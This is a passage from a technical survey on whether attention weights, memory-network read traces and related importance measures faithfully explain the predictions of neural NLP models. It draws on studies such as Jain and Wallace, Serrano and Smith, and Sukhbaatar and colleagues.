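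With the transformer, this became a claim about whole architectures. Tran, Bisazza and Monz (2018), in *The Importance of Being Recurrent for Modeling Hierarchical Structure*, wrote that networks built only from attention "promise to be more interpretable than LSTMs by visualizing attention weights". They tested this on subject-verb agreement by counting how often each of a transformer's eight attention heads gave the subject the highest weight when the model correctly predicted whether the verb was singular or plural. Two heads in the upper layers often did, though less often when the subject was further from the verb. They found it hard to say exactly what the various heads did. Because they plotted only correct predictions, the results don't show whether these two heads gave other words the highest weight when the model was wrong.

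### Translation attention and human alignments

Translation offered a way to test heatmaps on many sentences at once, because people had already marked which words correspond in collections of translated text. The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Let $A$ be the links that a system proposes, $S$ the links that human annotators marked as sure, and $P$ all the links they accepted as at least possible. Then

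$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when nothing matches.

Luong and colleagues compared attention weights with human word alignments for 508 English-German sentence pairs. They made their models produce the human translation, so that the output words would be the ones the annotators had aligned, and linked each German word to the English word with the highest attention weight. The alignment error rates were between 0.34 and 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a program built to align words. This is an impressive result for attention, since the models had learned only to translate and the alignments were a "by-product".

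How closely attention matches human alignments depends on the design of the model. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (Ghader and Monz, 2017) compared two German-to-English systems. One passes the result of each attention step on to the next, which gives the decoder some record of the source words it has already used. Its alignment error rate was 0.37, while the simpler system without this connection had a rate of 0.60. The alignment program GIZA++ scored 0.31 on the same data. Without such a test, a reader shown heatmaps from the two systems could not tell that one was so much less reliable as an alignment.

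The system with better alignments also translated better, by 27.18 BLEU to 23.85. However, Ghader and Monz found that attention should follow human alignments as closely as possible only for some words. They measured the mismatch separately for each part of speech, using all the weights and not only the highest one. The mismatch was almost twice as large for verbs as for nouns, yet the system predicted verbs better. The correlation between mismatch and prediction error was also lower for verbs. They argue that translating a verb requires information from other words, such as its subject, so spreading the weights is useful.

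That explanation is plausible, but it also shows why alignment is an imperfect test. Human annotators, who link a verb to only 1.2 source words on average, record which words correspond in meaning rather than which words a particular model needs for its prediction. So a heatmap may differ from the human alignment either because it is a poor guide to the model or because it correctly shows the model using context.

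In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found a more puzzling mismatch. They compared the attention weights of University of Edinburgh translation models for six language directions with the output of fast-align, an automatic aligner. The first column of figures shows how often fast-align chose the source word with the highest attention weight. The second shows the share of the total weight that fell on the words fast-align chose.

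| Direction | Highest-weighted word matches | Weight on aligned words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, all the alignment points appeared to be off by one position, but the translations were good. They knew of no intuitive explanation. German-to-English was an outlier among the six translation directions, but they had seen equally large divergences with other training data.

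Two features of these models may be relevant. Each encoder vector carries context, so a decoder could learn to get information about a word from the neighbouring position. It is also not obvious which output word a set of weights belongs to. In a footnote, Luong and colleagues say that for most of their scoring functions they assigned the weights to the word the decoder had just produced, not the word it was about to predict. Their low error rates depend partly on that choice, and assigning the same weights to the next word would shift the whole heatmap. This is a guess at the cause of the German-to-English result, since those models came from different software and five of the six showed no such shift.

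A user who trusted the German-to-English system's heatmaps would usually have matched an output word to the wrong source word, and could not have detected the mistake from the quality of the translations.

### What people think of heatmaps

Classification and question answering have no ready-made alignments, so researchers asked people which words mattered. In one of several such studies summarised by Bibal and colleagues, Sen and colleagues (2020) had people highlight the important words in texts they were classifying, with around 70% agreement. The attention weights of bidirectional recurrent networks matched the highlighting fairly well, especially on words that the annotators agreed were important.

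Vashishth and colleagues (2019) showed judges the three words with the highest weights in each of 200 examples and asked whether those words were relevant to the prediction. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Bibal and colleagues take this as a sign that the top words can form a plausible explanation. But kappa only measures agreement, and it would also be high if the judges had all rejected the same words, so interpreting it requires knowing the share of words they accepted.

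Other results give less support to reading attention weights as a model's reasons. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that on several datasets LSTMs put a significant amount of attention on punctuation, which few people would accept as a reason for a prediction. Sood and colleagues (2020) compared attention weights with the eye movements of people answering questions about a text. The two were more alike on easier questions. Among LSTMs and convolutional networks, models whose attention differed more from people's were less accurate, but this was not true of XLNet, a transformer.

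All these studies compare attention with human judgments, so they test only whether it is plausible. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, also tested whether it was faithful. Their LSTM reads a sentence that mentions two people or things and classifies the attitude or effect of one towards the other. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", the word "hurt" shows that socialized medicine has a negative effect on Medicare. With ordinary training, the model put its attention on "Medicare". The team then trained a second version with a penalty for attention that differed from the words annotators had marked as the reason.

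The team used a form of leave-one-out, masking each word instead of deleting it, to find the word the model relied on most. They then checked the words in order of attention weight and counted how many came before that one. They also added up the weight on all the words ranked above it. This test is simpler than the correlation and erasure experiments that other groups ran, but it closely matches how someone uses a heatmap.

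Extra training on the annotators' words worked for sentences about one thing helping or harming another. When the model's prediction was correct, the ordinary version needed about 8.5 checks and had 78% of its weight on words ranked above the most influential one. After the extra training, these figures fell to about 2 checks and 10%.

Crowd workers also favoured the retrained attention on a second collection, of news sentences expressing opinions. In around 700 comparisons, they called it a sensible explanation 93.3% of the time, against 87.9% for the ordinary version. They preferred the retrained version in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 18.0%, and the rest were draws. The team showed them only examples that both models had classified correctly and with reasonable confidence, which may have made the heatmaps look better than usual. But when words were checked in order of their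 retrained attention weight, it took 17 checks on average to reach the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 68.8% of the weight. Zhong and colleagues expected random attention to leave 50% above it, so by their measure the explanations that people found sensible were worse than random. They suspected this was because annotators had marked phrases averaging more than four words in this collection, including many words the model did not need.

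The 50% chance benchmark is probably too harsh, because it is fair only when the weights are roughly even. If a model puts nearly all its attention on one word, almost any other word will have far more than half of the weight ranked above it. The result does not prove that influential words tend to get less weight. This matters little to someone using the heatmap, who would still have to check about 17 words, starting with the darkest, to find the one that affected the prediction most.

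## What does a memory network let a reader see?

Memory networks store the sentences of a text separately and select which ones to read for each question. A reader can see, for example, that a network answered "office" after reading "Joe left the milk" and "Joe travelled to the office". People usually explain an answer by citing a fact, and these sentences come closer to that than a heatmap over single words does. How well they explain the answer depends on how the network learned to select them and on what it does with them afterwards.

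### Selecting sentences outright

Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014), in *Memory Networks*, introduced a network that puts each sentence of a story, in its original words, into the next free memory slot. For a question $x$, it scores every stored sentence $m_i$ and selects the best match. It then searches again, using the question and the selected sentence together:

$$o_1 = \arg\max_i\, s(x, m_i), \qquad o_2 = \arg\max_i\, s([x, m_{o_1}], m_i)$$

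Here $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the indices of the selected slots, and the score $s$ compares learned vectors for the words in the two texts. In the paper's example, Joe picks up milk in the kitchen, travels to the office, leaves the milk there and goes to the bathroom. For the question "Where is the milk now?", the first search selects "Joe left the milk" and the second selects "Joe travelled to the office". A final step scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and those two sentences, and "office" scores highest.

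Only the question and the selected sentences enter that final step, so sentences that were not selected cannot affect the answer at that point. Softmax attention does not guarantee this, because every input keeps some weight. A selected sentence may still be unnecessary. The group's standard model always selected two sentences, even when one was enough to answer the question, and only a later version learned when to stop selecting.

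A hard choice of the single best sentence is difficult to train with gradients, so the team used stories in which the supporting sentences were already marked, an approach called strong supervision. Training pushed the scores of the marked sentences above those of all the others by a fixed margin. Because the network was trained to select supporting sentences, its selecting the right ones in a new story is little evidence of what it would have relied on without that supervision.

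Real text rarely comes with the sentences that support an answer marked. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) generates such markings automatically in bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. A program simulates a small world in which people walk about, pick things up and put them down, and it generates a story from these events. Because the program tracks the state of the world, it can supply both the answer to each question and the facts needed to reach it. One task needs a single supporting fact, another needs two, and others involve counting, negation or finding a path between rooms. Each task has 1,000 training and 1,000 test questions. The vocabulary is about 150 words, and a task typically has four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues admitted that strong supervision is usually unrealistic and that bAbI could not replace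 real data.

### Learning where to read

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, did without the marks by replacing the hard choice with attention. Their network gives each sentence two learned vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for content, and represents the question by a vector $u$. One hop, or round of reading, is then

$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i, \qquad u' = u + o$$

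The first two steps are ordinary attention, with the question as the query. The third adds the attention output to the question vector, and the next hop starts from the sum, $u'$. After the last hop, the final layer predicts the answer. Every step is smooth, so the network can learn from questions and answers alone.

The best-known example is the question "What color is Greg?". The network had never received the marks in the second column.

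| Sentence | Supporting fact | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian is a frog. | yes | 0.00 | **0.98** | 0.00 |
| Lily is gray. | | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brian is yellow. | yes | 0.07 | 0.00 | **1.00** |
| Julius is green. | | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greg is a frog. | yes | **0.76** | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The network correctly answered "yellow". The weights suggest a simple chain. The question mentions Greg, so the first hop mostly reads the sentence about Greg. Adding that sentence to $u$ brings in "frog", which leads the second hop to the other frog, Brian. The third hop reads Brian's colour.

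These weights are easier to interpret than attention over the hidden states of a recurrent encoder, where each state also carries information about nearby words. Here $m_i$ represents only sentence $i$, as a sum of its word vectors, adjusted for word order, plus a learned vector for how recent the sentence is. In another trace the question is "Where is Sandra?", and the first hop puts 0.97 of its weight on "Sandra journeyed to the garden". The third hop puts all its weight on the next sentence, "Then she went to the hallway". That sentence doesn't contain Sandra's name, so the network must have found it by its position in the story.

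### What the number of hops shows

On bAbI, both kinds of memory network did far better than an LSTM. With 1,000 training questions per task, the LSTM's mean error was 51.3%, compared with 6.7% for the best memory network trained with marked facts and 12.4% for the best end-to-end model, which had to find the facts itself. With 10,000 questions per task, the figures were 36.4%, 3.2% and 4.2%, so the marks mattered much less once there was more data.

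Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained versions with one, two and three hops but otherwise the same setup. The table gives each version's error rates in percent after training on 1,000 questions per task.

| Task | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two supporting facts | 62.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Three supporting facts | 76.9 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Basic induction (as with Greg) | 47.4 | 51.3 | 3.5 |
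| Mean of all 20 tasks | 25.8 | 15.6 | 13.3 |

Varying the number of hops gives better evidence than a trace, because it shows what happens when the network cannot chain its reads. With one hop, the network can answer questions that need one fact but fails badly on those that need two. Greg's question needs three sentences in sequence. On that task, two hops were no better than one, but a third nearly eliminated the errors.

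However, a hop does not necessarily fetch one fact, because it can spread its weight over several sentences. On questions with three supporting facts, two hops did slightly better than three. Some training runs also failed badly, so the team trained the single-task models ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. Another three-hop design still got 51.0% of the induction questions wrong, so the third hop made the chain possible but did not guarantee that the network would learn it.

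The comparison also covers whole tasks, and a network may use its hops in general but not in the way the trace suggests for a particular question.

### What the weights leave out

It is possible to write down exactly how the sentences contribute to an answer. The network adds the result of each hop to $u$, so after $K$ hops the final vector is the question vector plus everything it has read. If $w_a$ holds the final layer's weights for answer $a$, the score for that answer is

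$$w_a \cdot u^{1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_i p_i^{k}\,(w_a \cdot c_i^{k})$$

where $k$ counts the hops. The first term is the contribution of the question itself. After that, each sentence contributes its attention weight multiplied by $w_a \cdot c_i^k$, which may be large, small or negative. A trace that lists only the weights $p_i^k$ omits this second factor, as a list of attention weights does for RETAIN, the heart-failure model.

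The formula also treats the weights as fixed, which matters more here than in RETAIN. "Greg is a frog" may add almost nothing directly to the score for "yellow". If the chain works as it appears to, the sentence matters because it directs the second hop to Brian, but the formula doesn't count that effect. The split also doesn't work for every version of the model. The end-to-end model with 4.2% error sets negative entries of $u$ to zero after each hop, so the contributions no longer simply add up. "End-To-End Memory Networks" reports that this change was crucial for the positional and path-finding tasks.

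A memory network still has a hidden state. Sukhbaatar and colleagues pointed out that when every hop uses the same learned matrices, the model is a recurrent network, with $u$ as its hidden state and one update per hop. A reader can see which sentences the model reads at each hop but not what $u$ holds afterwards, and $u$ determines both the next read and the answer. It is as unlabelled as the state of an LSTM, but it changes only three times, not once for every word of a story, and the reader knows which sentences went into each change.

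Two wrong answers that the team published show where the trace of attention weights helps and where it doesn't. In the path-finding example, the correct route from the kitchen to the bedroom is south and then west. The network answered "north, north" after all three hops put their full weight on an irrelevant sentence, "The hallway is north of the kitchen". The trace locates the mistake, since no hop put any weight on the sentences about the garden, which is on the correct route.

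The other story says that a red square is below a red sphere and that the sphere is below a triangle. The network answered "no" when asked whether the triangle is above the square. All its weight was on the two supporting facts, but the story had no other sentences, so the weight could hardly have gone elsewhere. The mistake must have come from how the network combined the sentences, which the weights don't show.

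Even perfect agreement with the marked facts would not prove that a network used them properly. Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed a trace for each of the 20 tasks and concluded that the model learned to focus on the right sentences for most of them. One example per task is weak evidence, especially since bAbI marks the supporting facts, which makes it easy to count how often the highest weight falls on one across a thousand questions. Researchers still rely on isolated examples. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026), which describes a new lookup memory for language models, attributes "inherent interpretability" to its slots and illustrates this with a case study of one search task.

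Ordinary text is also less suited to such traces than bAbI. The same team trained the network to predict the next word, with each slot holding one earlier word, and it slightly outperformed a tuned LSTM. On average, some hops concentrated on the most recent words while others gave roughly equal weight to every position in memory. A reader can't learn much from equal weights on a hundred words. (Those were averages over a whole test set, though, so the weights for any one prediction may have been more selective.)

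### When the network writes its own memory

A store of complete sentences is easy to read but grows with the text. *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021) notes that the number of slots increases in proportion to the data, which makes these networks hard to scale. The end-to-end network kept only the 50 most recent sentences on bAbI, although stories had up to 320. The 2014 network could save time by scoring only sentences that contained a word from the question or one with a similar meaning. A relevant sentence may therefore be missing from a trace because the network did not keep or score it.

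The Neural Turing Machine, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at Google DeepMind introduced in 2014, has a fixed number of memory locations and learns what to write in them. At each step, a neural network called the controller produces one set of weights for writing and another for reading. The controller can find a location by its content or its address. The first experiments used abstract tasks, such as sorting and recalling sequences, and a small memory. It had 128 locations, according to a passage quoted in *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016), a blog summary. The same laboratory later designed the Differentiable Neural Computer.

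A trace of a memory network records which locations it wrote to and read from at each step. If the network wrote to location 7 while processing the third sentence, and read that location just before answering, the third sentence may be a source of the answer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) uses this idea to explain a variant of the Differentiable Neural Computer. The method keeps a history of reads and writes, links each memory location to the inputs stored there, and uses the links to rank parts of the input by importance.

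These links are weaker than those in a memory network with one sentence per slot. The write weights are never exactly zero, so every step changes every location a little, and someone has to decide how small a change to ignore. The controller writes its own output, which may combine the current input with information kept from earlier steps. Because the method treats the controller as a black box, it can trace a location back to the step when the controller wrote to it but cannot establish what information the controller put there.

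### Testing whether the memory matters

The direct way to test a trace is to change what the network reads. One could delete "Brian is yellow" from Greg's story, or force the third hop to read "Julius is green", and see whether the answer changes. A simulated world like bAbI suits these experiments because the program can compute the correct new answer. Jain and Wallace ran similar tests on bAbI, but for attention over LSTM states.

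*Memory Wrap* (2021) reports a different check for image classifiers. Its model attends to a set of stored example images when it classifies a new one. The check feeds the stored image with the highest weight back in as the input, with a fresh set of stored images, and compares the resulting prediction with the original. The two usually agreed, and the paper concludes that the ranking by weight is reliable. Agreement shows only that the model classifies the two images alike. Only a leave-one-out test on the memory would show whether the stored image influenced the original prediction.

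Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, collected the terms of service of 100 online companies, in which legal experts had marked potentially unfair clauses. The experts also wrote the possible reasons for unfairness in plain English sentences, including 28 for clauses that let a company end the contract. One such reason is that the company may close an account left dormant for a set time. The network stores these reasons in its memory slots and reads them while classifying a clause, and the team proposed that the reasons it reads could explain the result. The design is attractive because a lawyer would recognise the statements in memory as reasons.

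In *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* (2021), a follow-up on 30 of the contracts, Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni measured how often the network used the reasons in its memory. They replaced softmax with a function that lets every weight be low at once, so the network could ignore its memory, and counted a reason as used if its weight reached 0.5. They trained the network both with and without labels linking each unfair clause to the right reasons. The figures are percentages of the unfair clauses.

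| Clause type | Memory used, trained without marks | Memory used, trained with marks | A right reason used, trained with marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 31.1 | 68.9 | 64.4 |
| Unilateral change | 16.9 | 85.4 | 73.0 |
| Content removal | 1.7 | 67.2 | 41.4 |
| Limitation of liability | 3.7 | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| Unilateral termination | 0.0 | 100.0 | 47.1 |

Without the marks, the network mostly ignored the reasons. On termination clauses it never used one, yet its F1 score was 0.602, compared with 0.508 for an LSTM without memory. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed clauses and false alarms. Reasons with weights below the 0.5 cutoff can still have some effect, since the cutoff is arbitrary. But a network does not necessarily rely on its memory just because people can read it. End-to-end networks learned to use their memory on bAbI because the answers were in the stored sentences,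 whereas a contract clause usually contains enough evidence to be classified without the memory.

Training with the marks improved the explanations without clearly changing the classifications. The network then always used its memory for termination clauses, though it picked a right reason less than half the time, and its F1 score rose to 0.660. The team found no statistically significant differences in the classification results it tested. They also added the memory to DistilBERT, a small transformer. Trained with the marks, it picked a right reason for 85.1% of termination clauses, but its F1 score was 0.737, compared with 0.748 without the memory. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not strictly require the stored knowledge. The reasons may therefore be legally correct but have had little effect on the classification.

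One of the paper's methods could have helped to settle this. To decide which reasons to keep in a smaller memory, it compares the model's loss on a clause with and without the memory. This intervenes on the model, but it removes all the reasons together and then divides the credit among them by attention weight, so it assumes that the weights are right. Removing only the cited reason would avoid that assumption.

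A consumer lawyer may not need that test, since anyone can check a stated reason against the clause itself. The test matters more to a developer who wants to know why the classifier missed an unfair clause.

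## Do attention weights pick out the inputs that decide a prediction?

In 2019, two groups independently found that attention weights were an unreliable guide to which words decided a prediction when a recurrent network had processed the text first, and a much better guide when no encoder had mixed the words together. They were testing the usual assumption that the darkest words in a heatmap decided the prediction. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other measures of importance, while Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed highly weighted items to see whether the model's answer changed.

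### Comparing two rankings

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital notes. They also covered question answering and natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every test text they ranked the words by attention weight, ranked them again by gradient or leave-one-out importance, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

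$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, $C$ is the number of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings, and −1 for reversed rankings. If two rankings of "dull slow film" differ only in the order of "slow" and "film", $C$ is 2 and $D$ is 1, so $\tau$ is 1/3.

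The group's two main kinds of encoder were a bidirectional LSTM, which mixes context into each word's vector, and what they called an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately. The table gives the mean $\tau$ between attention and each importance measure, averaged over labels where the paper lists them separately.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
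|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Type of anaemia (hospital notes) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| CNN (questions on news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI (inference) | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.39 means that the two rankings agree on about 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On bAbI, they agree on only about 58% of pairs for the LSTM and 92% for the averaging encoder, but the averaging encoder was markedly worse at question answering. The film reviews make a fairer comparison because the two encoders classified text about equally well.

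Some of the averaging encoder's advantage comes from simple arithmetic. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. With this encoder, the word at position $t$ affects the output only through its own term in the weighted average, so its gradient importance is roughly proportional to

$$\alpha_t\,|w^\top h_t|$$

where $w$ holds the final layer's weights. The attention weight is itself one of the two factors, so a high correlation is hardly surprising. With an LSTM, a change to one word also changes the vectors at other positions, and the formula no longer holds. Leave-one-out doesn't fix the attention weights, however, and the averaging encoder had a higher $\tau$ on that measure too, by about 0.375 on average. So the difference between encoders is not just a product of how the group computed gradients.

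Kendall's tau also has a weakness, because it counts every pair of words equally. A long review contains many words like "the" and "of" that hardly matter, and if their order is close to random in both rankings, they lower $\tau$ even when the rankings agree on the important words. Jain and Wallace accepted this shortcoming, but replied that such noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. The exception was SNLI, where leave-one-out agreed with attention at least as well as with gradients. Their reply is good, but attention may still agree with the other measures on the top few words, which are the ones a person looks at in a heatmap. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this possibility, and also that nobody has established how high a correlation needs to be before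 attention counts as a reliable explanation.

### Removing items until the answer changes

Serrano and Smith's test doesn't depend on the order of unimportant words. They trained six classifier designs on each of four datasets, giving 24 models. The models sorted Yahoo questions by topic or predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten possible labels. Three designs applied attention to all the words at once. The other three followed the hierarchical network of Yang and colleagues, and for these they tested only the final attention weights, which are over sentences. Each group of three included one design with a bidirectional GRU encoder, one with a convolutional encoder that combines each item with its close neighbours, and one with no encoder.

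The test removes an item by setting its attention weight to zero and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one. In the review "dull slow film", with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing "dull" would raise "slow" to 0.73 and "film" to 0.27. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. The encoder does not run again, so any trace of "dull" in the other two vectors remains. The test therefore shows only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the final layer. This is easier than identifying the words that matter, and attention ought to manage it if it explains anything.

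Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing only the highest-weighted item with that of removing a random one. The highest-weighted item nearly always had the larger effect, and most exceptions were near-ties in attention. But the effects were often tiny. In the hierarchical models with GRUs, neither removal changed the predicted label in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically attend over ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggested that documents often repeat their evidence. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

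They then removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the model's decision changed. If attention identifies the items behind a decision, this should take few removals. For comparison, they also removed items in random order and in order of gradient, meaning how much the probability of the model's current answer would rise if an item's attention weight increased slightly.

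In the models with encoders, the attention ranking often did better than random order but clearly worse than the gradient ranking. In each of these 16 models, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. In ten of the models, it did so in over half of all documents. Multiplying each gradient by the attention weight often gave a slightly better ranking than the gradient alone.

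None of the rankings gave short explanations for the recurrent models that applied attention to words. These models usually attended over hundreds of words, and with some rankings nearly all of them had to be removed from a typical document before its label changed. A heatmap with five dark words would misrepresent such a decision, because the model would predict the same label without those five. The results also exclude documents whose label never changed.

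The decisions of models without an encoder flipped after far fewer removals, and attention generally gave as good a ranking as the gradient, or a better one. The convolutional models came in between. This fits what Jain and Wallace found with their averaging encoder, and both groups suspected that recurrent encoders spread information about a word across many positions. However, the models without an encoder were between 1.5 and 6.4 percentage points less accurate than the matching models with GRUs.

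A test in the paper's appendix is more favourable to attention. Serrano and Smith found that in 14 of the 24 models, removing attention's top-ranked item flipped more decisions than removing the gradient's. So when removing one item was enough to flip a decision, attention was often better at finding it. The gradient ranking did better overall because it needed fewer removals when several items had to be removed.

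Part of the gradient ranking's lead may also come from the sign of the gradient, an effect the experiment did not isolate. The gradient ranking started with the items that most supported the current answer and left those that opposed it until last. Attention weights have no sign, so the attention ranking could start with an item that opposed the answer, and removing such an item makes the model more confident in its answer.

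### Results by task

Serrano and Smith studied only text classification, which may be the task where attention matters least. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, replaced the learned attention weights with equal weights in models for several tasks. They did this either throughout training and testing, so that the model could adapt, or only when testing a model trained with normal attention. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for translation, which they scored with BLEU.

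| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment) | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| AG News (topic) | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| CNN (question answering) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Sentiment and topic classifiers hardly need their attention weights, whereas models for inference, question answering and translation do much worse without them. For the classifiers, which read single texts, removing the highest-weighted item had nearly the same effect as removing a random one, even when the two items' weights were far apart. For the other models, the difference was substantial.

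Vashishth and colleagues explained the contrast between single-text tasks and tasks such as translation by how each word is scored. In a sentiment model, a word's score depends only on its vector and on learned parameters that are the same for every review, so the weight works much like a gate in an LSTM. In translation or inference, the score also depends on something outside the text, such as the decoder's state or a second sentence. They concluded that the weights in single-text models are not really attention and do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

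The experiments support a distinction between tasks, but comparing attention to a gate adds little to them, because gates can also help explain a model. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, used an LSTM's gates to explain how it remembers whether a subject is singular or plural. If attention over a single text is a poor explanation, that is because changing the weights makes little difference to the prediction, not because attention resembles a gate.

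In the SNLI model as the paper describes it, the second sentence affects the attention weights over the first, but the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's vectors. Making the weights equal therefore removes all information about the second sentence, which helps explain why accuracy falls to about 34%, the level expected from guessing among three labels. This shows that the model needs its attention weights, but not that the words with the highest weights are the reason for a particular label. The translation result is more informative because a decoder with equal weights still receives an average of the whole source sentence, yet it loses a third of its BLEU score even when trained with equal weights.

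Other evidence gives little support to the idea that attention is a good explanation whenever a task involves two texts. Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention and gradients for the LSTM were no higher on SNLI than on film reviews, and lower on the CNN and bAbI questions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) reports that Thorne and colleagues (2019) found LIME more accurate than attention at explaining an LSTM for natural language inference. So a model may depend heavily on its attention weights even when ranking inputs by those weights is a mediocre guide to its decisions.

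In a study by Vashishth and colleagues, human judges considered the three highest-weighted words relevant in 84% of the film reviews and 98.5% of the bAbI questions. These high plausibility ratings hide the fact that attention mattered far more to the bAbI model's answers than to the film-review model's predictions.

### Disagreement among importance measures

Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a good explanation should agree with gradients and leave-one-out. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, examined this assumption by measuring how well newer importance measures agree with one another. They trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention and the transformer DistilBERT on five datasets. The measures included LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input. DistilBERT has many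 attention layers, so they combined its attention weights into one score per word. The table gives the mean $\tau$ between integrated gradients and three other rankings.

| Model and dataset | Attention | LIME | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDB | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, SNLI | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DistilBERT, SST | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
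| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

For the LSTM on film reviews, the other measures agree fairly well with each other but not with attention. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are expected to agree because they are similar methods, but LIME agrees with them too, even though it works by changing the input and doesn't use gradients. Jain and Wallace's conclusion therefore holds up for recurrent sentiment models. On SNLI, attention agrees with integrated gradients about as well as the other measures do, so a low correlation there isn't evidence against attention in particular. For DistilBERT, almost none of the measures agree with each other, so the test cannot be used to judge attention.

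Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop evaluating attention by rank correlation. They cite the disagreement between methods, and also note that a low $\tau$ can make similar explanations look unrelated. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between them was 0.01. They also doubt that the words in a text have a single correct ranking. If two words together create a contradiction, it is hard to say which is more important. Instead, they propose trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition for the case at hand. That may help in choosing a useful display, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, human judgment can establish only that an explanation is plausible.

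Leave-one-out misses repeated evidence, so it can be wrong even where attention looks right. If a review contains "awful" and "terrible" and either word would be enough for a negative label, leave-one-out scores both at zero. Attention might give each a weight of 0.5, which seems much fairer, but the disagreement would count against attention in a comparison of the two methods.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, handles this case properly. It adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every order. "Awful" changes the result when it is added before "terrible" but not when it is added after, so each word receives half the credit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that neither attention weights nor leave-one-out scores can be Shapley values, except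 in trivial cases such as equal attention to every input.

They also proved that attention flow, a processed form of attention, does qualify. It treats the weights in a multi-layer model as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much can flow from each word to the output. The proof guarantees a fair division of the total flow among the words, but that total is not the model's prediction, so a word with a large share may not have influenced the answer.

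### Words that count against the answer

One review in Vashishth and colleagues' study reads "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The model gave the highest weights to "great", "too" and "bad". A reader who knows that the model called the review positive can guess that "great" helped and "bad" didn't, but, as in RETAIN, the weights don't show whether a word helped. Jain and Wallace's correlations could not detect this problem because they used only the size of each word's effect, not its direction.

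Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested the direction separately. They took the item $x^*$ that an explanation ranked highest and measured how the model's confidence in its predicted answer $\hat{y}$ changed without it:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

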